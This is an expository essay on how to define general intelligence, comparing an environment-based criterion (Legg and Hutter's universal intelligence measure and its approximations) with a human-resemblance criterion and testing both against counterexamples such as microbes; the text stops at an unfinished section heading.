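# Defining general intelligence: outcompeting humans across many environments, or resembling an enhanced human

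## Two criteria for calling an intelligence general

Researchers in artificial intelligence commonly use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn and act well in many different kinds of situations, rather than just one. Humans have more of it than other animals do. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays. Beyond such easy cases, there is little agreement about what the term means. The question has become more important in practice because several companies now say they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with this ability.

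People tend to use one of two criteria for calling a mind or machine generally intelligent. Under the environment criterion, a system is generally intelligent if it outcompetes humans across a wide range of environments. An environment is whatever responds to the system's actions, such as a chessboard with an opponent, a currency market, or the open sea. Under the human-form criterion, a system is generally intelligent if it resembles a human with enhanced abilities.

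The two criteria often agree. A program that talked, planned and did research much as a person does, but faster and with a better memory, would probably meet both. They would disagree about a machine from another planet that senses its surroundings by radio echo, has nothing like speech, cannot follow a story or recognise a face, and shows no sign of boredom, fear or curiosity about humans. If put in charge of a chemical plant, a fishing fleet or a trading account, it starts in ignorance each time and within weeks outperforms people who have spent their careers there. This machine is generally intelligent by the environment criterion but not by the human-form criterion, since it hardly resembles an enhanced human. A system can also meet the human-form criterion and fail the environment criterion. A faithful copy of a human mind, with a much larger memory but running at a thousandth of the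 normal speed, would resemble an enhanced human in most respects but lose almost every contest with a time limit.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the University of California, Riverside, predicts that AI will probably be a "strange intelligence," superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with occasional errors that few humans would make. The paper defines general intelligence by the breadth of goals and environments in which a system succeeds, so strangeness alone does not make a system less general.

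The environment criterion comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wrote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The definition includes goals because nobody could observe intelligence in an agent that had no objective. It includes a wide range of environments because coping with one fixed, familiar environment takes no adaptation, and Legg and Hutter wanted "intelligence" to mean dealing with possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), credits them with condensing some seventy earlier definitions into this one. He finds two ideas in it that other authors often treat separately, skill at particular tasks and the capacity to adapt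 to new ones. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) shows this range: the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote of "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and Peter Voss of "the ability to learn anything".

None of these definitions mentions humans. Legg and Hutter's describes a scale, which they later turned into an equation. The environment criterion adds a cut-off by requiring a system to outperform humans.

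Both criteria define general intelligence by reference to humans, but the human-form criterion requires a closer resemblance. In his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Pei Wang sorts research projects by how much of human intelligence they try to reproduce. Some copy the structure of the brain. Others aim at human behaviour, at solving problems that only humans can now solve, at cognitive functions such as memory and reasoning, or at a general principle of rational action. Wang orders these aims from the most concrete description of human intelligence to the most abstract. The human-form criterion belongs near the concrete end and the environment criterion near the abstract end.

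### Humans and chimpanzees

Both criteria try to capture an ability that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, illustrates by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and the human brain is only about three times as large, yet humans learn an enormous variety of domains that chimpanzees do not. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct but can learn to build both, and can go on to design a dam with a honeycomb of bracing inside it. Humans have even sent probes to other planets, though none of our ancestors left more children by being good at orbital mechanics.

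Humans cannot have evolved a separate instinct for each of these pursuits, because most of them did not exist while the human brain was evolving. Yet humans are better than chimpanzees at all of them. This suggests that shipbuilding, algebra and rocketry require some of the same mental work, and that human brains do this work much better than chimpanzee brains. It does not show what the work consists of. A few new mechanisms, improvements to old ones and greater brain size could all contribute to the human advantage.

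Human achievements also depend on accumulated knowledge. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan points out that schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, and that this does not make the children more intelligent than those people. Accumulated knowledge explains this difference between generations, but not why a chimpanzee in the same classroom would fail to learn calculus. The comparison between species therefore still holds, although it cannot show how much of any human achievement a single unaided mind could have managed.

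The comparison does not make humans general without limit. People learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, although walking is objectively the harder problem. No human, however clever, can recover a long random string from its cryptographic hash, a code computed from the string in a way designed to be irreversible. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but insists that some are more general than others. In a 2007 paper that Wang quotes, he and Goertzel claimed only that AGI would have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and humans are much more general than chimpanzees.

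General intelligence is hard to define because humans are the only known species that has it to such a degree. With a single example, it is hard to tell which human features make intelligence general and which are incidental to being a primate. The environment criterion considers only the outcome, which is success in domains for which nothing prepared the agent. The human-form criterion includes many more human features, in case some of them matter.

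### The term AGI and its neighbours

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on weapons that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference in November 1997. He used the phrase for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take over in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that they need be neither conscious nor modelled on the brain, and expected them to turn out "only roughly anthropomorphic". He therefore measured machines against human abilities without requiring them to resemble humans. The phrase did not catch on. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial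 and asked friends for a better one, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that existing programs were "weak", and philosophers knew it as John Searle's name for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later, when someone pointed it out to him. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, and annual conferences began in 2008. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed by Scientific American, describes the new name as an attempt to recover the field's original goal after specialised successes such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" for everyone else's research.

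Goertzel also liked the resemblance to the g factor, a statistical finding about people, but the resemblance has caused confusion. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, g, to explain this. In his data, marks in French correlated with marks in English at 0.67 and with g at 0.88. If g is the only thing two tests share, their correlation equals the product of their separate correlations with g, so English would have to correlate with g at about 0.76. Researchers still dispute whether g is a real property of minds or an artefact of what a culture teaches and tests.

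The g factor concerns differences among members of one species, while the comparison with chimpanzees concerns what nearly all members of that species have. A group can have general intelligence without a g factor, or the reverse. A thousand identical copies of a brilliant scientist would all be generally intelligent, but they would yield no g factor because their scores would not vary. A batch of pocket calculators with batteries in different states of charge might well yield a g factor, because those with fresh batteries would do better at addition, division and square roots alike, but this would not make the calculators generally intelligent.

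Human-level AI is a related concept, but it refers to a level of performance, whereas generality refers to how many kinds of task a system can handle. George Musser treats these as separate dimensions in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict text, were barely articulate, yet the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas considers them to have been general already. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and had already said in a talk (Goertzel 2007) that he disliked the term "human level intelligence". A mind could therefore, in principle, be general and still weaker than ours.

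Superintelligence is a higher level of performance on the same scale. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes it as greater ability at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans. According to Agüera y Arcas, many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence. The environment criterion makes it easy to confuse the two, because "outcompetes humans" can refer to an average adult, most professionals or the best living specialist in each field. On the last reading, over a wide enough range of environments, the criterion describes a superintelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter is similarly loose in referring to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

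### Testing a definition by counterexample

Philosophers test a definition by looking for cases where it gives the wrong answer. A definition of general intelligence is too broad if something that is not generally intelligent satisfies it, which means the definition does not state a sufficient condition. It is too narrow if it includes an unnecessary condition, so that something generally intelligent fails it. A test case can be impractical, but it must be possible and clear enough that people can agree on the answer before they consult the definition.

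Any criterion for general intelligence needs some agreed cases to start from. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, covered by the philosophy site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks offered two. They said that humans are paradigm examples of general intelligence and that a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic, though they accept that there is no sharp line between the two. Most parties to the dispute accept both cases, but the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and these can trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. Her argument counts against a single all-purpose faculty, but much less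 against the claim that some minds are more general than others, since a mind with such trade-offs can still handle a far wider range of problems than a chimpanzee's can.

In their commentary, Chen and his colleagues started from a common informal definition of general intelligence: a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. In a Daily Nous comment thread, some readers objected that this is too broad, and others that it is too narrow. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a lookup table, which pairs every possible input with a stored reply, could in principle pass any test conducted through a keyboard, yet he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. Daniel Story raised the commentary's own example of a disembodied alien that communicates by radio. The commentary treats the alien as obviously intelligent, but Story objected that it fails the definition because it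 lacks motor control, which he counts among the core cognitive abilities of humans. Defenders could revise the definition, deny that the table meets it or that the alien fails it, or accept these results and reject the intuitions that conflict with them.

The environment and human-form criteria need a small correction before the same test can be applied to them. Stated with a plain "if", each gives only a sufficient condition, but people who use them as definitions also mean "only if". Read that way, both criteria exclude ordinary adults, the one paradigm case that almost everyone accepts, because an ordinary adult neither outcompetes humans across a wide range of environments nor has enhanced abilities. The easiest remedy is to count humans as general from the start and apply the criteria only to other candidates. Another is to require only that a system match humans across those environments,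 or resemble a human with or without enhancement. Arguments about machines can use either version.

The two criteria face different objections. Critics of the environment criterion say it is too broad to be sufficient for general intelligence, because viruses thrive almost everywhere, a lookup table could hold winning moves for any number of games, and a bundle of narrow programs could beat people at each task on a long list. Critics of the human-form criterion mainly say it is too narrow to be necessary, since an intelligent machine from another planet might not resemble a human. Few people doubt that something resembling an enhanced human would be generally intelligent, provided the resemblance goes deeper than manner and appearance. Defenders of the environment criterion therefore have to add conditions, while defenders of the human-form criterion have to relax some. But a condition strict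 enough to exclude the virus may also exclude the alien machine, and a resemblance loose enough to include the alien machine may no longer have much to do with humans.

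## Scoring an agent across all environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They drew this definition from a survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which contains 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Their definition combines three features that many of these share: intelligence is a property of an individual that interacts with its surroundings, it is related to success at some objective, and it depends on how well the individual adapts.

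In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) deliberately leave reasoning, planning and abstract thought out of their definition of intelligence, although 52 experts once signed a statement that named all three. They regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they think an agent might produce the same effect with capacities that humans lack. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this approach among the closest to a consensus on how to define intelligence in both humans and non-humans.

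Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for dogs, flies, robots and chatbots as well as people, and tests designed for humans work poorly on other agents. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses, so a visual test could underrate them. Some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic problems, which are trivial for a computer. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, and a relative score would be of little use for machines, since some may perform many orders of magnitude better than others and machines as a whole keep improving. Legg and Hutter therefore looked for an absolute scale and based it on the theory of computation, because that theory does not depend on any species or culture.

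### Building the formula

To turn their definition into a number, Legg and Hutter used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Rewards replace instructions because most machines, like dogs, can't understand a task explained in words.

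In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins heavily favour heads, an intelligent player will notice after a while and start guessing two heads.

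Legg and Hutter define the agent π as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. Neither rule describes inner workings, so π could stand for a program or a person pressing keys.

The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. Which of two agents collects more can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, however, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead,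 and for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter took "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment of this kind that a computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate. This includes games of chance, because a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. They argue that this range is wide enough for the real world, since a computer could simulate every law of standard physics in this sense.

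There are infinitely many of these environments, so equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference machine. The choice of machine can change how agents rank. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random bits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the string itself. The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it, and ten extra bits reduce it to 1/1,024.

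Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter write as the Greek capital upsilon, is the weighted sum of an agent's values over all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. They concluded that a measure of intelligence should reward agents for using the razor.

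Following Occam's razor does not always give the best result. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note for every yes. A sensible player soon says yes each time. But in the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes, and a dim player who happens to say no survives. A good measure has to favour the sensible player on average. The weights help because the version without the shooting takes fewer bits to describe and so counts for more.

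A complex environment can be very easy. For example, an environment full of intricate patterns could give the maximum reward whatever the agent did, but its weight would still be low because it is complex. Legg and Hutter accept this because Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. There is some reason to doubt that appeal, because a good rule for guessing which world one is in does not settle how much success in each world should matter. A shipping company, for example, cares about the ports it uses, however many bits it takes to describe them. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the sum also assumes one can meaningfully compare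 different environments and combine them in a single measure. Before weighting, a value of 0.7 at chess must count exactly as much as 0.7 at foraging.

### Which agents score high

Legg and Hutter checked their formula on simple agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even simple patterns. A second agent records the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This agent scores higher than the random one in almost every environment. It also scores higher overall than Deep Blue, which plays superb chess but earns little reward in other environments, and chess has only a small weight in the total score.

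The table-keeping agent still misses some easy rewards. In one environment the agent can press only "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it switches. It cannot learn to alternate because its table ignores its previous action, but it can learn to if it records the last two cycles. Even this improved agent does badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where it can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down and earns sixteen times the reward for resting in that cycle. An agent that looks only one reward ahead stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs. Each improvement raises Υ, as one would hope. Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

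AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. No computer could run it. Υ is based on the mathematics of AIXI, so AIXI scores highest partly by construction, but Hutter also proved that AIXI converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent could do so.

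Legg and Hutter could not say where humans fall on the scale. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from human eyes, ears and skin, and most computable environments don't produce such signals. They suggested that humans might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, and said that finding out would require experiments.

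### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

No procedure can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K(μ) means finding the shortest program that describes μ, and confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable.

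Legg and Hutter do not regard this as a defect in a definition. They compare their definition of intelligence with the definition of a random sequence as one that contains no regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so statisticians run a finite set of tests. If those tests defined randomness, a patterned sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. Legg and Hutter would likewise rather keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for better estimates. This defends Υ as a concept, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular machine outscores humans still needs an estimate.

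*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces an approximation called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Legg and Veness generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Each extra bit in a random program makes it half as likely to turn up, so simple environments appear more often in the sample, and a plain average of an agent's results already gives them more weight. Legg and Veness therefore didn't need to calculate K, the true complexity of an environment, but they knew only the length of one program that computes the environment.

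In each cycle, the program read the agent's recent actions and wrote an observation and a reward scaled to between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which removed those that would run forever and some that were just slow. They also added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that some environments would involve chance. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

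Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. One acted at random. Another, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action and ignored all observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order they had expected. From lowest score to highest, these were the random agent, Freq, the three versions of Q-learning from simplest to most refined, and MC-AIXI. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model took longer to learn. Giving it more simulations per move consistently raised its score, but giving it more history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

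These results show that one can estimate something close to Υ and that the estimate ranks a few simple learning programs sensibly. The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or reversed the order of reward and observation. But they had tried only one basic reference machine, and they called this a single data point. They tested no humans, but mentioned a related experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning in environments with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns in those environments suited algorithms better than people. If that is right, a machine could outscore humans on this kind of test without being better at anything humans normally do.

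### What "outcompeting humans" adds

Legg and Hutter count it as an advantage that Υ does not depend on how any other agent performs, humans included. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, describes a continuum of machine intelligence on which human-level AGI comes well before the endpoint, universal AI. It characterises superintelligence by comparison with people, as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Under the environment criterion, a machine might outcompete humans in at least three ways, by having a higher weighted total, by doing better in most environments, or by defeating them when both compete in the same environment.

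A small example shows how the weighted total can mislead. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, replaces Υ with a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1 on a finite list of tasks, and this example does the same. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A machine scores 1 in the first and 0 in the other two. A human scores 0.4 in all three.

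| | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/4 | Weight 1/8 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Human | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

The machine has the higher total, although it is useless in two of the three environments and loses to the human in both. The human would have to score about 0.57 in every environment to match it. If the machine were instead strong only in the environment with weight 1/8, its total would be only 0.125 and the human would win easily. A weighted total therefore penalises specialists in complex environments, such as Deep Blue, much more than specialists in simple ones. It also does not show whether success is concentrated or spread over many environments, so a separate measure of evenness is needed.

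With infinitely many environments, no single one needs to have as much weight as in this example, but a machine could still build up its total from the simple ones as a group. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's performance on the simpler ones almost completely determines its Υ. The 100-bit cutoff is probably too neat, because complex environments have tiny weights individually but are very numerous, and Legg and Veness found that programs of 20 symbols or more still made up a significant share of their sample. However, the sum must converge, so an agent could fail in every environment beyond some level of complexity and still get almost the same score.

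Counting the environments each side wins avoids this problem. In the table, the human wins two environments to one. The count weights every environment equally, but it ignores margins, so a machine that narrowly beat humans in 51 environments and failed completely in 49 would still win. A compromise is to add up the weights of the environments each side wins, but in the toy case the machine would then win by 1/2 to 3/8.

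"Most environments" also has no clear meaning when there are infinitely many. Suppose the environments are numbered, and a machine wins in every even-numbered one and a human in every odd-numbered one. In numerical order, this looks like a draw. But if the same environments are listed with two odd numbers after each even number, the human seems to win two-thirds of the time.

Even with a finite list, counting wins can produce a circle:

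| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Agent C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

B beats A in two environments out of three, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two, so counting wins cannot rank them. A numerical score such as Υ never produces such a cycle. The cycle matters less for the environment criterion than for a full ranking, since the criterion requires only that a machine beat humans, but one could still arise among a machine and two people with different strengths.

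### Alexander's vote among environments

Alexander, a research analyst at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, treats comparing two agents as an election in which the environments are the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if both earn the same. One must then choose a rule for turning the votes into a result.

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits the choice of voting rule. With three or more options and a finite number of voters, if a rule respects unanimity and compares any two options only by how the voters rank those two, it must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's preference always prevails. Alexander's elections have three options, since either agent may be more intelligent or they may be equal. A dictatorship would mean judging intelligence by a single environment, and he proves that this cannot work when environments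 involve no chance. For any agent and any one such environment, another agent can earn the same reward by repeating the first agent's moves while ignoring everything it observes.

In 1972, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann found a way around Arrow's impossibility theorem when there are infinitely many voters, which here are environments. It uses a free ultrafilter, which we can think of as a list of winning blocs of environments. Whenever the environments are split into two groups, exactly one group is a winning bloc. A winning bloc stays winning if more environments join it, and the environments that two winning blocs share also form a winning bloc. No single environment is a winning bloc, so no finite set is one either. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward than B form a winning bloc.

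This rule cannot produce circles. If A beats B in one winning bloc and B beats C in another, then A beats C everywhere the two blocs overlap, and that overlap is itself a winning bloc. Two simple majorities, however, can overlap in less than a majority. In the circle above, B beats A in environments 2 and 3, and C beats B in environments 1 and 3, but these majorities share only environment 3.

Under Alexander's rule, as in a win count, the margin of victory does not matter. An agent that earns 10,000 more than its rival in some environment gets no more credit than if it had earned 0.00001 more. He defends this by noting that for every environment there is an otherwise identical one with rewards 10,000 times larger, so the size of a reward is largely a matter of units. This defence is weaker against Legg and Hutter, who limit the total reward in every environment to at most 1.

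Ignoring margins does let Alexander prove a result about teams. He defines a team as an agent that acts as one of its two members if its first observation is an even number and as the other if it is odd. Under his rule, if each member of one team is more intelligent than its counterpart on another, the first team is more intelligent too. This can fail for scores that count margins. Suppose there are two equally weighted environments, one that starts with an even number and one that starts with an odd number. The first team's member for even numbers would score 0.4 in the even environment and 0.9 in the odd one, and its member for odd numbers would score 0.9 and 0.4. Both members of the second team would score 0.5 in each environment. Each member of the first team has a higher total than its counterpart, 1.3 against 1.0, but acts only in the environment where it scores 0.4, so the first team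 totals 0.8 and the second 1.0. Alexander leaves open whether this can happen with Υ itself.

His method has found some use in theory. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares agents by this kind of vote because attempts to prove the desired results with Υ had failed. The method cannot be used to judge an actual machine, because mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot exhibit one, and the result depends on which one is used. If a machine wins every even-numbered environment and a human wins every odd-numbered one, the machine ranks higher under some ultrafilters and the human under others. Alexander also warns that his rule is not really appropriate for people, because it assumes that agents stay the same from one environment to the next. In practice, anyone who wants to count wins against humans has to choose a finite list of environments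 and defend the choice.

### Competing in the same environment

Both the weighted total and the win count compare agents that face each environment separately, whereas in ordinary speech, to outcompete someone often means to beat them while both are present. In the formula, an opponent can appear only as part of an environment. Alexander gives the example of a list of chess programs. Each program defines two environments, one in which the agent plays white against it and one in which the agent plays black, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Two agents can then be compared by their results against the whole list, without playing each other.

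A direct match between two agents can rank them differently from their total scores. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows paper beats one who always shows rock, but if most of the opponents on the list show scissors, the rock player earns far more. Direct matches can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as the three moves in this game do.

When agents share an environment, each can also gain by making things worse for the other. Suppose either of two fishing fleets could catch 90% of its quota if it had a bay to itself. When both are there, one blocks the harbour mouth, catches 20% of its quota and leaves the other with nothing. It has outcompeted its rival but caught much less than either could have caught alone. Its victory is weak evidence of how well it would fish elsewhere, just as a virus's spread at the expense of its human hosts is weak evidence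 of how well it would do in other environments.

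## Microbes, institutions and wealth as counterexamples

Critics of the environment criterion often begin with organisms that do well almost everywhere without thinking. *FAI FAQ draft* gives two sample answers from a planned guide to "friendly" AI, meaning AI that is safe for humans, and uses Legg and Hutter's one-line definition of intelligence. In response, a reader on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, asked whether this definition made viruses and cockroaches more intelligent than humans, since they feed and multiply in a much wider range of environments, though "maybe not in space". The reader wanted a definition that was general, measurable and "not confused with a bacterial infection".

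The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Viruses, bacteria and cockroaches achieve their ends in more environments than humans do.
2. Viruses, bacteria and cockroaches are not generally intelligent.
3. Therefore, success across a wide range of environments is not sufficient for general intelligence.

Few people would dispute the second premise, but the evidence for the first is mixed. Bacteria far outweigh humans. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, viruses 0.2 billion and humans 0.06 billion. Even if the estimate for bacteria were ten times too high, they would still outweigh people more than a hundredfold. The estimate for viruses could be wrong by a factor of twenty, so viruses may weigh less than people. All the arthropods on land, including cockroaches, contain about 0.2 billion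 tonnes of carbon.

Microbes also live in places where no human could survive unaided. About 90% of bacterial biomass is deep underground, mostly in aquifers and beneath the seafloor, and *Biodiversity restated* (2025) cites detections of bacteria or similar organisms at altitudes of 57 to 77 kilometres. But finding a cell at that height does not show that it can feed or multiply there, and many underground bacteria are barely active. Humans rank above microbes when the measure is how much living mass moves and how far. According to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025), bacteria and similar organisms account for well under 50 gigatonne-kilometres a year, while humans account for about 4,000 and their cars for another 40,000.

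These figures compare huge groups of species with a single one. No single kind of bacterium lives in all these places, and one that thrives in the human gut would die in a hot spring. The measles virus reproduces in nature only in people, and the German cockroach lives almost entirely in buildings that humans keep warm. Compared with other individual species, humans do very well, living in deserts, on tundra and on remote islands. The first premise is therefore doubtful as a claim about actual species. However, the objection requires only one possible organism that succeeds widely without thinking, such as a mould that could grow on almost any surface.

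### Adding a range of goals

A reply in the same thread proposed an easy fix: define intelligence as the ability to achieve "a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments". This excludes microbes because they do much the same thing everywhere. A bacterium in a gut, a pond or a wound makes more bacteria. If the goal were to keep the pond clear or heal the wound, the bacterium would fail unless multiplying happened to help.

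Legg and Hutter's formula already includes this repair, although their one-line definition does not make it explicit. Each environment in the formula sets its own rewards, so an agent that does well across environments has to pursue many different ends. Legg and Veness's test uses paired runs, and an organism that multiplied regardless of the rewards would lose in one run what it gained in the other, averaging zero like the random agent.

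One objection to the proposed fix is that an agent exists in one world and pursues one goal, so what matters is whether it can solve unexpected subproblems. A possible reply is to count subgoals as goals. A person who wanted only to have grandchildren might still have to dig a well, learn a language and talk a bank out of a foreclosure. But bacteria also have subgoals, such as finding sugar, repairing their DNA and pumping out poisons, and counting finely enough can make that list long. The number of subgoals matters less than whether they are unexpected. Dealing with a bank is unexpected because people did not evolve to do it, whereas bacteria did evolve to find sugar. On this reading, the fix amounts to requiring that the agent be able to learn.

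Another answer in the thread was to ask whether the agent could also achieve goals other than its own. This works if the agent's abilities can serve those goals. A simple way to check is to offer payment. Someone with no interest in chess will try to play well for money, and a capable machine whose only goal was to own paperclips would prove theorems for anyone who paid it in paperclips. No payment could get a virus to do anything but reproduce. So an agent with a single ultimate goal can still pass the revised test if it can pursue many other things as means to that goal.

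### Survival as a measure of success

The microbe objection counts surviving and multiplying as success. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) applies a similar standard to general intelligence and finds its record poor. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted some 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria have lasted at least 2.7 billion years. When an asteroid helped kill off most dinosaurs, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and could shelter in burrows or water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they breed more slowly, even though large brains seem to help individual birds survive. He adds that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species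 using it, since humans have invented nuclear weapons and may engineer pandemics.

Klotz accepts that persistence is only one possible measure and that 300,000 years is too short a period for firm conclusions. His comparison is also uneven, because horseshoe crabs are a long line of related species, none of which has lasted 450 million years, and the human line of descent is just as old as theirs. With only one highly intelligent species to study, nobody can tell whether its dangers come from general intelligence or from something peculiar to humans.

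Even if Klotz is right, his argument does not imply that horseshoe crabs are more intelligent than people. He asks whether general intelligence helps a species survive, which is an open question only if intelligence means something other than survival. Survival is also only one goal, and intelligent agents sometimes risk it for others. A government that builds nuclear weapons may deter a rival while making human extinction more likely. The long survival of simple organisms is therefore a good reason not to measure intelligence by survival, but it does not count against a criterion that requires success at many kinds of goal.

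### Evolution and markets

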